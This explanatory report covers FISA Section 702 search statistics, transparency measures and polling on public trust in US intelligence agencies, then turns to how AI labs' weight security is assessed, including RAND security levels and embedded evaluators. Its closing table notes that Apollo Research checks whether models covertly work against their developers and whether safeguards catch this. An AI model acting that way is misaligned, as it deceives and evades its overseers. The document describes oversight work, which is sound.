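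Much of this was already FBI policy when Congress passed RISAA in April 2024. The bureau's system stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default in 2021. Since September 2023, the bureau had also required written reasons before each search for a U.S. person and a lawyer's approval for every batch of searches. RISAA mainly added advance approval for all U.S. person searches and a Justice Department audit of each one within 180 days.

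RISAA set the audit requirement to end by 20 April 2026, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). The inspector general thought the department should keep reviewing every search after that. If the department goes back to checking samples, future compliance rates will be weaker evidence than those for 2024 and 2025.

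### How much of the fall came from counting

The FBI counted about 3.4 million searches in the year ending in November 2021, including repeated searches for the same term. A year later, the FBI could remove the duplicates, and ODNI's report for 2022 gave both counts, 204,090 searches by the old method and 119,383 by the new one. Removing duplicates therefore cut the 2022 figure by about 41 per cent.

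Comparing 3.4 million with 119,383 mixes the two counting methods, but exaggerates the fall only slightly. With duplicates removed from both years, the figure fell by 96 per cent, from about 2.96 million to 119,383.

A better reason for caution is that one event inflated the 2021 figure. According to PCLOB staff, the FBI ran 3,171,012 searches in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second half, a 93 per cent drop that followed the change in the default setting. The staff add in a footnote that almost all the searches in the first half came from a few large batches run by a single user, who was looking for potential American victims of a Russian cyber threat. In June 2021, the FBI also began requiring lawyers to approve batches of 100 terms or more. The new default may have helped, but it cannot account for most of the drop.

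Single events distort other figures too. When an NSA report mentions an American, the agency usually replaces the name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", and officials who need the name can ask for it. The NSA revealed 12,873 identities on request in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025. ODNI attributes the increase to one report about foreign hackers and American infrastructure. A critic who saw only the totals might suspect political spying.

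The FBI has used the same counting method since 2022, so a change in method does not explain the falls of 52 per cent in 2023 and 90 per cent in 2024. The FBI's stricter policies began seven months before RISAA, so the yearly totals cannot show how much of the 2024 fall was due to the law.

Even with consistent figures, people can choose a convenient starting point. A one-page official summary, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), highlights the 94 per cent drop between 2022 and 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) highlights the latest increase, which ODNI describes as slight. The article also presents 5,518 and 7,413 as monthly figures for December 2024 and November 2025, but they are totals for the twelve months ending in November 2024 and November 2025.

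### The participants filter

These comparisons assume that the FBI recorded its searches. From 2014, one of its main systems for storing FISA data included a tool called the participants filter, which agents used after running an ordinary search. The tool listed the people who had been in touch with the targets and let the agent pick one and read that person's messages. Its drop-down menu also showed how often each person appeared in the results.

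Suppose an agent searched for the email address of a suspected hacker in Iran. The agent did not need the approval that RISAA requires for U.S. persons, because the suspect was a foreigner abroad. The results might include messages to and from a professor in Ohio. The agent could then choose her name in the filter and read her messages without asking a supervisor or writing down a reason.

The FBI saw using the filter as narrowing the results of a search it had already recorded, so its system did not require agents to get approval or give a justification, and did not log each use.

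Justice Department lawyers noticed the tool in August 2024 while reviewing an FBI field office. In February 2025 they concluded that each use was a new query, because the system ran a more specific search with the chosen person's account as a search term, instead of just sorting the earlier results. The department informed the surveillance court and told the FBI to switch the filter off, which it did that month. The FBI then rebuilt the tool so that it recorded each use and required the same information as any other search. After the department approved the new version, the FBI switched it back on later in 2025.

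Auditors cannot recover the earlier searches because the system kept no record of them. The Justice Department thought that most, though not necessarily all, would have met the three-part test if the original search had. It found no evidence that agents had used the filter for improper searches of Americans, but such evidence would have been hard to find without logs.

The PCLOB staff concluded that the risk to privacy was probably minimal. With rare exceptions, the filter showed agents only messages their first search had already found, so they could have read them by scrolling through the results.

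This is a good argument that the filter exposed few additional messages, but the rules are mainly meant to stop agents from singling out an American without a good reason. In the example, the agent had a reason to look at the hacker and might have had none to look at the professor. The staff accept that choosing an American in the old filter counted as a U.S. person query and that agents probably had not met the extra requirements.

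The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) is much harsher, arguing that the FBI systematically violated RISAA, that the true number of searches in 2024 is probably unknowable, and that the reported improvement in compliance "cannot be taken at face value". It adds that the 2025 figures are also incomplete, because the court's unpublished March 2026 opinion reportedly describes similar tools at the FBI, NSA and CIA.

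The figures are incomplete, as the Brennan Center says, but the fall in searches is probably real. The filter was also available in 2022 and 2023, so those totals are too low as well. Agents would have had to use the filter for about 51,600 more American terms in 2024 than in 2023 to cancel out the fall. Some may well have turned to it as ordinary searches became more trouble, and the Justice Department had heard anecdotes about agents reading through data by hand to avoid running searches. An increase that large seems unlikely, but nobody can rule it out.

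Its criticism of the compliance rate is stronger. The 98.9 per cent rate in *Section 702 by the Numbers* covers only searches that the FBI itself had identified as U.S. person queries, so an agent who skipped the approval process by using the filter could not lower it. According to the inspector general, the FBI's internal auditors also had no logs from a second search system until March 2025.

Older audits suggest that agents' understanding of the rules had improved before RISAA. The FBI's auditors checked 2,159 searches of FISA data from the year to March 2021 and found that 82 per cent met the test. Of 558 searches from July 2021 to March 2022, 96 per cent did. Both samples included data from ordinary FISA surveillance as well as Section 702, and neither could have covered unlogged uses of the filter.

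In CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel and prominent defender of RISAA, called the drop in searches dramatic and the law's most significant effect. He thought most uses of the filter would have been proper, but acknowledged that there was no data to show whether some were improper.

### The missing estimate of Americans' messages

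The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages it collects incidentally under Section 702. Elizabeth Goitein, a surveillance expert at the Brennan Center, told the Senate that officials admit the number is large but have refused lawmakers' requests for even a rough figure (Goitein 2026, *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*).

The last public total for all Section 702 collection is from 2011, when the NSA was gathering more than 250 million internet transactions a year. Goitein estimates from the growth in targets that the total is now closer to one billion, and thinks it safe to assume that millions of these communications involve Americans. Her estimate assumes that each target still produces roughly as many messages as before, which nobody outside the government can check. But the part collected from the internet's main cables more than tripled between 2011 and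 2021, to 85.3 million transactions a year, even though the NSA stopped "abouts" collection during that period.

Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall were asking for an estimate before the Snowden disclosures. In 2012 the intelligence agencies' inspector general told them that the NSA could not produce one without violating Americans' privacy. An email address does not reveal its owner's nationality, so analysts would have to investigate people they would otherwise have ignored. Members of the House Judiciary Committee from both parties asked again in 2016. Dan Coats promised to pursue the number when he was nominated as Director of National Intelligence, but in June 2017 he told the Senate that an accurate count was not feasible. He also objected that counting would take analysts away from foreign threats.

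Critics have proposed several ways around these problems:

- **Sampling.** The NSA could check a random sample of messages by hand, as it did for the surveillance court in 2011, and then delete the notes.
- **Location as a substitute for nationality.** The NSA could count phone calls with a US number at one end, or internet messages that start or finish at a US internet address. The oversight board recommended counts of this kind in 2014.
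- **Encrypted matching.** Kulshrestha and Mayer, computer scientists at Princeton University, proposed a method in *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2022). The NSA would supply an encrypted list of accounts in its data, and email companies would supply encrypted lists of their American users. The calculation would reveal only the total number of matching messages, so neither side would see the other's list.

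None of these methods would produce an exact count. Location doesn't reliably show nationality when an American is travelling or a foreigner is visiting, and encrypted matching would need help from companies that may not know where their users live. Sampling would also intrude on some people's privacy.

The official objections to a precise count are reasonable, but they are much less convincing against a rough estimate. ODNI already publishes an estimate of the number of targets that it knows is imperfect, and agencies presume whether someone is a U.S. person when they lack proof. ODNI could similarly publish a range for incidental collection and explain its assumptions. Even a wide range would help Congress, which otherwise cannot tell whether a warrant requirement would protect the messages of thousands of Americans or millions.

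### What companies may reveal

Companies that receive secret orders could provide a partial check on the government's figures. In 2013 Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo and LinkedIn asked the surveillance court for permission to publish how many they had received. Press reports had suggested that the NSA had direct access to their servers, and the companies wanted to show that the orders affected only a small share of their users. They dropped the case in January 2014, when the Justice Department agreed to let them publish approximate numbers.

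The USA FREEDOM Act turned a version of that deal into law. Companies may report only in bands how many secret demands they receive, including FISA orders and national security letters, and the bands are wider for more detailed categories. A company that separates the demands by type must use bands of 500 or 1,000. If it combines them all into one figure, it can use bands of 250 every six months or 100 once a year. It may also report the number of accounts affected, in bands of the same width. Some of the figures must be at least six months or a year old.

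A company that received three demands in six months would publish the same band, 0–249, as one that received 240. Readers can therefore follow large changes at the biggest companies but learn almost nothing about small companies.

Twitter challenged the system in October 2014, after the FBI refused to let it publish exact numbers. It argued that the restrictions violated its First Amendment right to free speech. The government replied that exact figures would show foreign spies and terrorists which services it was watching and which were safer to use. In 2020 a federal judge in California ruled for the government after reading a classified statement that Twitter's lawyers were not allowed to see. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in March 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

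The government's argument is strongest for a small service, where a change from zero orders to one might warn a target. It is weaker for a company with hundreds of millions of users, where a particular user would learn very little from one more order. Yet the law applies the same bands to both.

The bands also prevent anyone from using the companies' reports to verify ODNI's totals. ODNI counts a foreigner with accounts at three companies as one target once analysts have linked the accounts, but each company would report the account it holds. Adding up the companies' figures could expose a very large error in the official count, but the bands would hide a discrepancy of several thousand.

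## Did public trust recover?

The intelligence agencies adopted their transparency principles in 2015 to win back public trust, but later polls give little sign that publishing more has worked. Most Americans have regarded the agencies as useful throughout the period. Only about half think the agencies respect Americans' privacy, and that share has risen and fallen since 2017 without a lasting trend. Opinion on both points also depends on which party holds the presidency.

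### Trust and trustworthiness

People can think an intelligence agency does its job well and still doubt that it respects their privacy. Slick, Nguyen and Busby's *2023-2024 Survey of Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* reports that 83 per cent of adults in 2024 called the intelligence agencies effective at preventing terrorist attacks, but only 48 per cent called them effective at respecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. A poll that asks only for a general opinion of an agency combines these two judgements.

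The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more trust is not a sensible aim in itself, because people who trust a dishonest or incompetent institution get hurt. People should trust institutions that deserve it and distrust those that don't. By that standard, a fall in trust can be a success. For example, someone who thought less of the FBI after reading the 2022 court opinion on its improper searches would have had good reason to.

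### The first polls after the leaks

Two polls published in the same week of June 2013 found levels of support for NSA surveillance that differed by 19 points. The Pew Research Center and *The Washington Post* asked 1,004 adults about the NSA's use of "secret court orders to track telephone calls of millions of Americans" to investigate terrorism. *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (Pew Research Center, 2013) reports that 56 per cent called this acceptable. Gallup asked about government efforts to compile phone logs and internet communications, and only 37 per cent approved, according to *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says* (Los Angeles Times, 2013). Pew's question covered only phone calls, mentioned the courts and asked whether the program was acceptable, which is a lower bar than approval. Since two reasonable questions produced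 such different results, only answers to the same question are worth comparing over time.

Pew did repeat one question. It asked whether people approved of the government's collection of telephone and internet data "as part of anti-terrorism efforts".

| Survey | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| 12–16 June 2013 | 48% | 47% |
| 17–21 July 2013 | 50% | 44% |
| 15–19 January 2014 | 40% | 53% |
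| Spring 2014 | 42% | 54% |

The ten-point fall between July and January is too large to be sampling error. It coincided with months of further leaks and with the government's first big declassifications.

Obama gave his speech on surveillance reform on 17 January 2014, during a Pew Research Center poll of 1,504 adults. Pew's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* reports that half of respondents had heard nothing about his proposed changes and 41 per cent had heard only a little. Among those who had heard something, 73 per cent expected the changes to make little difference to privacy. Approval was the same on the three nights after the speech as on the two nights before.

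The poll ended two days after the speech and four days before the oversight board published its report on the phone records, so it could have measured only an immediate reaction to the speech. By spring, people had had time to hear about both, and approval was still within two points of its January level.

People can disapprove of a program without distrusting the agency that runs it. The NSA's general reputation barely changed over this period. In Pew's polls, 54 per cent of Americans viewed the agency favorably in autumn 2013 and 51 per cent did in January 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In post-Snowden era, NSA maintains surprisingly favorable image*.

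In the winter of 2014–15, after the oversight board had published two reports and ODNI its first statistics, Pew came closest to asking whether trust had changed. *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, 2015) surveyed 475 adults, of whom 87 per cent had heard of the surveillance programs. Among this group, 61 per cent said recent news had made them less confident that the programs served the public interest, and 37 per cent said more confident. The sample was small, with a margin of error of 5.6 points, and the question offered only those two answers, which probably pushed people with unchanged views into picking one. Even so, the result is hard to read as a recovery. The full sample split almost evenly, 48 to 49 per cent, on whether the courts were balancing privacy against the needs of investigators.

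Answers to one of Pew's older questions did return to their earlier pattern. Between 2004 and 2010, more Americans worried that anti-terrorism policies did too little to protect the country than that they restricted civil liberties too much. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about NSA surveillance, national security and privacy* (2015) describes a brief reversal in July 2013. By January 2015, concern about protection was again more common, by 49 per cent to 37. But this question measures fear of terrorism as much as confidence in the agencies, and the rise of the Islamic State in 2014 is a more likely cause of the shift back than any published report.

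### The Texas surveys

The University of Texas at Austin began yearly surveys in 2017 to test the agencies' assumption that openness would increase their legitimacy. The polling company YouGov questions 1,000 adults each time. Stephen Slick, a former CIA officer, directs the project.

In the survey, respondents rate how effective the "intelligence community" is at several tasks, including preventing terrorist attacks and "respecting the privacy and civil liberties of Americans". The published percentages combine the answers "very effective" and "somewhat effective". The question covers all the agencies together and does not mention surveillance. In another question, respondents choose among four descriptions of the agencies, one of which is that they play a vital role in protecting the country.

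| Year | Agencies are vital | Effective against terrorism | Effective on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 56% | 75% | 43% |
| 2018 | 59% | 83% | 51% |
| 2019 | about 67% | about 80% | about 50% |
| 2020 | 64% | 85% | 52% |
| 2021 | 60% | about 80% | 49% |
| 2022 | 56% | about 80% | 44% |
| 2024 | 62% | 83% | 48% |

The privacy rating was five points higher in 2024 than in 2017. The 2024 survey had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and a sample of the same size in 2017 would have had a similar one. When both figures are uncertain, the margin on the difference between them is larger:

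√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 points

A five-point rise is therefore at the edge of what chance alone could produce. Rounding adds to the doubt, since the unrounded difference could be anywhere between four and six points.

The starting year matters even more. The rating in 2024 was five points higher than in 2017, but three points lower than in 2018 and four points lower than in 2020. Two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain: the eight-point rise between 2017 and 2018 and the eight-point fall between 2020 and 2022.

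*Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (Slick, Busby and Burns, 2019) said the evidence did not support crediting the agencies' openness for the 2018 rise, though it was tempting to do so. After the next decline, *2022 Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (Slick, Busby and Nguyen) found no sign that transparency programs were having an effect. Slick, a former CIA officer, has no obvious reason to play down such an effect.

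Most respondents also think the agencies could share more with the public without becoming less effective. In 2017, 54 per cent agreed with this, rising to 65 per cent in 2018. The figure was again 65 per cent in 2024.

The university ran another survey in summer 2025, its first since the oversight board lost its quorum. In January 2026, *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* (Busby, Nguyen and Slick, 2026) still described those results as forthcoming.

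### Party loyalty

Americans' ratings of the intelligence agencies shift with the party of the president, most clearly when people judge work that is almost entirely hidden from them. In 2020, under Donald Trump, 79 per cent of Republicans but only 49 per cent of Democrats thought the agencies were effective in helping the president develop sound foreign policies. A year later, under Joe Biden, the figures were 51 per cent for Republicans and 85 per cent for Democrats. The agencies can hardly have changed enough in a year to explain the swing.

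Views on privacy follow a similar but less regular pattern. In 2020, Democrats were slightly more sceptical than average of the agencies' record on privacy (Busby, Oswal and Slick, *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence in 2020*, 2021). Under Biden, they became much more positive than Republicans. By 2022, 23 per cent of Republicans described the agencies as a threat to civil liberties, up from 6 per cent in 2020.

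Partisanship can also explain much of the five-point rise since 2017. Between 2017 and 2024, the share of Democrats who called the agencies effective on privacy rose from 51 to 65 per cent, while the share of Republicans slipped from 42 to 41 per cent. If published reports had reassured people, they would probably have had some effect in both parties. An increase almost entirely among the president's own supporters looks more like loyalty to him. But loyalty isn't the whole explanation, because Democrats also rated the agencies higher than Republicans did in 2017, when Trump was in office. He was then publicly attacking the agencies over their findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election.

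The partisan pattern is older than the transparency measures. In January 2006, 75 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats accepted the Bush administration's wiretapping without court approval. In June 2013, under Obama, 52 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats accepted the phone-records program. The two programs were different, and the second had court approval, but this cannot explain why Republicans became less accepting.

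Partisan shifts in trust have continued since Trump returned to office. *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (Kiley and Cerda, 2025) compares Pew's surveys of August 2025 and the year before. The share of Republicans with a favorable view of the Justice Department rose 18 points to 51 per cent, while the share of Democrats fell 27 points to 28 per cent. These changes largely cancelled out, and the department's overall rating fell only from 43 to 39 per cent, so a steady national average can hide large shifts within each party. Views of the FBI shifted by similar amounts.

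In its latest survey, of 5,062 adults in early autumn 2026, Pew found that 48 per cent viewed the FBI favorably and 36 per cent unfavorably (Atske 2026, *How Americans View Federal Agencies*). Interviewing began about two weeks after the administration missed its deadline for releasing the surveillance court's March opinion. But Pew asked about the FBI in general, not its surveillance, and did not ask about the NSA or CIA.

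### Why no poll isolates the effect of transparency

To show that publication restored trust, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before the leaks, just after them and after the reforms. The Texas surveys began four years after Snowden's disclosures, so nobody knows whether 43 per cent was a low point or the normal level. Pew's first question about approval of the data collection came a week after *The Guardian*'s article, so Pew has no earlier figure to compare it with.

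The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled Americans on a related question before and after the leaks. In 2011, 47 per cent favored letting the government read emails between people outside the United States without a warrant, which is close to what Section 702 allows, and 30 per cent opposed it. By August 2021, 27 per cent were in favor and 46 per cent opposed, according to *Americans warier of US government surveillance* (Tucker and Fingerhut, 2021). In a 2023 poll that SecurityWeek reported, 28 per cent supported listening to foreign phone calls without a warrant.

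Support for this kind of surveillance fell by 20 points over a decade in which the government published far more about it. It would be wrong to blame the publications, because the September 11 attacks were becoming more distant and the share of Americans who thought it sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights to fight terrorism fell from 64 per cent in 2011 to 48 per cent in 2023.

Confidence in the government also fell on matters unrelated to surveillance. *Americans less positive about civil liberties* (Kinnard and Swanson, 2021) reports that the share of Americans who thought the government did a good job of protecting the right to vote fell from 84 per cent in 2011 to 43 per cent in 2021. Over the same period, the share who gave it a good rating on protection from unreasonable searches, the right that surveillance most directly affects, fell much less, from somewhat less than half to about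 a third. This smaller fall may not mean that openness softened the decline, because the rating for searches was already low in 2011 and had less room to fall.

The agencies also did not become steadily more open. Slick and Busby (2020) point out in *Support for U.S. Intelligence Continues, Despite Presidential Attacks and Concerns Over Transparency* that intelligence leaders withdrew from public view during Trump's first term to avoid contradicting him. Yet the share of Americans who considered the agencies vital reached two-thirds in 2019, its highest level in the surveys. This counts against a simple link between openness and support. It is weaker evidence about the three transparency measures, because ODNI kept publishing its statistics and the government kept releasing court opinions throughout this period.

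### An experiment with the words "court approval"

Pew ran an experiment in July 2013 that avoids some of these problems. It asked 2,002 adults by telephone whether they would favor or oppose a government data collection program, and randomly varied the description. The program collected either data about communications or their content, and it covered either phone calls or emails. The description also mentioned or omitted court approval and, separately, anti-terrorism efforts, which made 16 versions in all.

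Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so differences in their answers must come from the wording or from sampling error. Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) reports that the words "with court approval" raised support by 12 points and that mentioning terrorism raised it by 9. Mentioning calls rather than emails made no difference. The most favorable description, in which the program collected only data about communications, had court approval and was aimed at terrorism, won 41 per cent support, and the least favorable won 16 per cent. In every version, more people opposed the program than favored it.

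The 12-point effect is the difference between two groups of about 1,000 people each, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It suggests that people care whether someone independent checks on surveillance. In a separate survey, Pew also found that opinions about court oversight were more closely linked to overall support than any other perception it measured.

But the people in the experiment learned only that a court had approved the program, not that the court heard only from the government or that it had yet to explain its legal reasoning. Knowing this, they might have given the court's approval much less weight. The experiment therefore also shows that an official check can increase support whether or not the check is a good one, which is why it is dangerous to treat trust as the goal. And it measured support for a hypothetical program moments after people heard it described, not lasting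 trust in an agency.

A better experiment would give some people a fair summary of a real document, such as the board's report on phone records or the 2022 court opinion, and give others nothing. A few weeks later, researchers would ask both groups what they believed about the program and how much they trusted the agency. If transparency works as O'Neill's argument requires, a reassuring document should raise trust and a damaging one should lower it.

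### Did opinion follow the agencies' conduct?

The nearest available test compares the polls with what is now known about the intelligence agencies' behaviour. In May 2021, 49 per cent of Americans called the agencies effective at respecting privacy. At the time, the FBI was still searching Section 702 data by default, and its agents often broke the rules. By July 2024 the FBI had tightened its controls and was searching for Americans far less often, but the share who called the agencies effective was almost the same, at 48 per cent.

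Bad news had no visible effect on the privacy rating either. The opinion that disclosed the FBI's improper searches of campaign donors and protesters came out in May 2023, yet the rating rose by four points between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, a change small enough to be chance. The FBI is only one of the agencies that the survey covers, so its conduct might have affected the answers only slightly, though its searches for Americans were the main subject of the debate over Section 702 in those years.

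Public opinion about the usefulness of the surveillance was not well informed in 2013. In June of that year, 53 per cent of Americans believed the government's collection of phone and internet data had helped to prevent terrorist attacks, and 41 per cent believed it had not (Pew Research Center, 2013). The oversight board's two reports of 2014 suggest that collection under Section 702 had helped and that the collection of phone records had not. Until the board published these reports, the public had no reliable way to tell the two programs apart.

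### Journalists, legislators and courts

Few people will read a 99-page court opinion, and the surveillance statistics were not designed for casual readers. In the 2024 Texas survey, 40 per cent of Americans got most of their news about intelligence from newspapers, magazines and network television, and 25 per cent from social media. Only 18 per cent relied mainly on official websites, testimony and statements. Defenders of the transparency measures can reasonably reply that the documents were for specialists. On this view, journalists, legislators and judges study the documents and then correct the agencies or explain the findings, so the public benefits without reading them.

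There is good evidence that this happened. For example, Congress tightened the rules on FBI searches after reading the court's opinions, and the European Commission relied on the oversight board. The courts are a weaker example because judges can sometimes read the classified record themselves.

This defence is more convincing than the agencies' original one, but it shows only that publication can make agencies behave better. For publication to increase public trust too, the specialists would have to agree on what the documents mean, and the public would have to believe them. When the FBI's search figures came out in 2026, officials emphasised the long-term fall while the trade press emphasised the latest rise, so readers could choose whichever suited their opinion of the president.

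Better-informed people are more likely both to value the agencies and to see them as a threat. In 2022 the Texas researchers identified the more knowledgeable respondents by asking people to name several European leaders. Of this group, 62 per cent called the agencies vital, compared with 53 per cent of the rest, and 25 per cent called them a threat to civil liberties, compared with 13 per cent. Naming foreign leaders is a crude measure of understanding surveillance, but the result suggests that if specialists did manage to inform the public, they might produce firmer opinions on both sides.

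The surveys provide very little evidence about whether people trust the specialists themselves. The Texas researchers describe the public as confused about who oversees intelligence, but they asked who *should* be principally responsible, which tests preferences more than knowledge. The answer options range from the president to investigative journalists but omit the oversight board and the agencies' inspectors general. After twelve years of reports from the board, these surveys had never included a question about what Americans thought of it.

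Experts also need public documents to work from. When Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, the court's March ruling was still secret. A citizen who wanted to rely on an expert had to choose between officials who called the program essential and critics who called it abusive, and neither side could show the ruling, which would have helped settle the argument.

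## How is the security of AI labs assessed now, and what is the public told?

As of late 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, are working in Anthropic's offices, and four organisations have agreed to assess models inside OpenAI. They are embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with staff-like access inside an AI company, though OpenAI gives its assessors much less access than Anthropic does. Their announced work concerns how models behave and how fast AI research is moving. No embedded assessor appears to have published a conclusion about whether a foreign intelligence service could copy either company's model weights.

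### What a thief would take

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Training such a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing. A government that had the weights could run the model on its own chips, where the company that built it could not watch for misuse, and could remove many of its safeguards with further training. The company could not take the copy back. Meta had this problem in 2023, when somebody posted the weights of its LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

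A state with strong AI labs of its own would mainly gain time by stealing a model. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the best models, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Stealing a model already on the market might therefore save such a state only a few months. An unreleased model would be more useful. Research secrets are valuable too, and Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that poor security could let bad actors steal a company's new algorithms even if the company never builds a dangerous model.

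### Hackers, insiders and suppliers

A state can combine several methods in one operation. Its hackers might break into an employee's laptop, an insider might tell them which machines hold the weights, and tampered software from a supplier might get them past the outer defences.

Each method has worked elsewhere. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed them. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

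Companies do not always report break-ins. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology, though not into the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told employees and the board that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and had no link to a foreign government. The public learned of the break-in from *The New York Times* fifteen months later.

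### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of how secure model weights are use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The report identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
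|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

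RAND recommended defences for each level, but a company could adopt all of them and still fall short if it applied them badly. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore a prediction about what would happen if a state agency attacked. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence for such a claim, because the company might not have noticed a successful one. Hiring skilled testers to attempt a theft gives better evidence, although no commercial team has the resources that RAND attributed to the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies.

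Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend stronger protection for models with more dangerous abilities. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI companies used SL3 as a benchmark, but the final version of July 2025 lets each company name the attackers it plans to stop, as long as these include outside criminals and insiders. The SL5 Task Force has been working out what the top level would require in practice.

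### What the companies themselves publish

The companies' own security teams can see the most, including the design of the defences, the access logs and the results of test attacks. They also decide what to publish. Anthropic was unusually specific about weight security in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections, named after a level on its own scale. It announced more than 100 security controls, a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

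An outsider can check the reasoning behind the last of these. Suppose a company caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second. A two-terabyte model is 16 million megabits, so copying it over the network would take at least

16,000,000 ÷ 100 = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.

That gives the security team almost two days to notice. But outsiders cannot check what the cap actually is, whether it covers every route out of the system, or whether anyone would respond to an alarm. They also have to take the two-person rule and the number of controls on trust.

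Outsiders can, however, read which attackers the protections were meant to stop. Anthropic's published policy covered criminal groups and most insiders, but excluded states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic therefore did not claim to be safe from a determined state, and this was the most useful fact an outsider could confirm. About a week before the announcement, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, which anyone could see by comparing the two versions of the policy.

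A more recent statement gives outsiders less to check. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders may eventually be able to judge whether the model was released late, but not whether the delay made its weights more secure.

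### Commercial auditors

AI companies that sell to businesses commonly hold two security credentials. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the company's controls and, in the fuller version, tests samples of records to see whether the controls worked over several months. For ISO 27001, an accredited auditor certifies that the company manages information security according to an international standard.

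These auditors can see internal policies, staff records and system logs, but only for the parts of the business the company includes in the audit. An audit can expose careless practice, such as leaving a former employee's account open, but the standards do not require a company to resist a foreign intelligence service. The public can usually see that a certificate exists, but customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to read the full SOC 2 report.

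Commercial firms can also serve as embedded assessors. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the lab, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. No agreed standards for such work existed when the arrangement began. An auditor that depends on its client for fees has a reason to be lenient, and without agreed standards, outsiders have nothing to check its conclusions against.

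### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outsiders the widest access that either company has announced. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides which passages fall into them. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

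Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. But the public can learn more from METR, since examiners' findings about a particular bank normally stay confidential.

The first results appeared on 5 November 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it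 could and could not discuss.

METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that Anthropic will allow an unwelcome conclusion to be published, but it does less to show that readers can judge the conclusion for themselves, since most of the best evidence is missing.

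Neither document assesses the security of model weights. Readers can easily miss this in French coverage, such as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), because the French word *sécurité* means both safety and security.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the announcement stating that, depending on the assignment, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models.

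| Assessor | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
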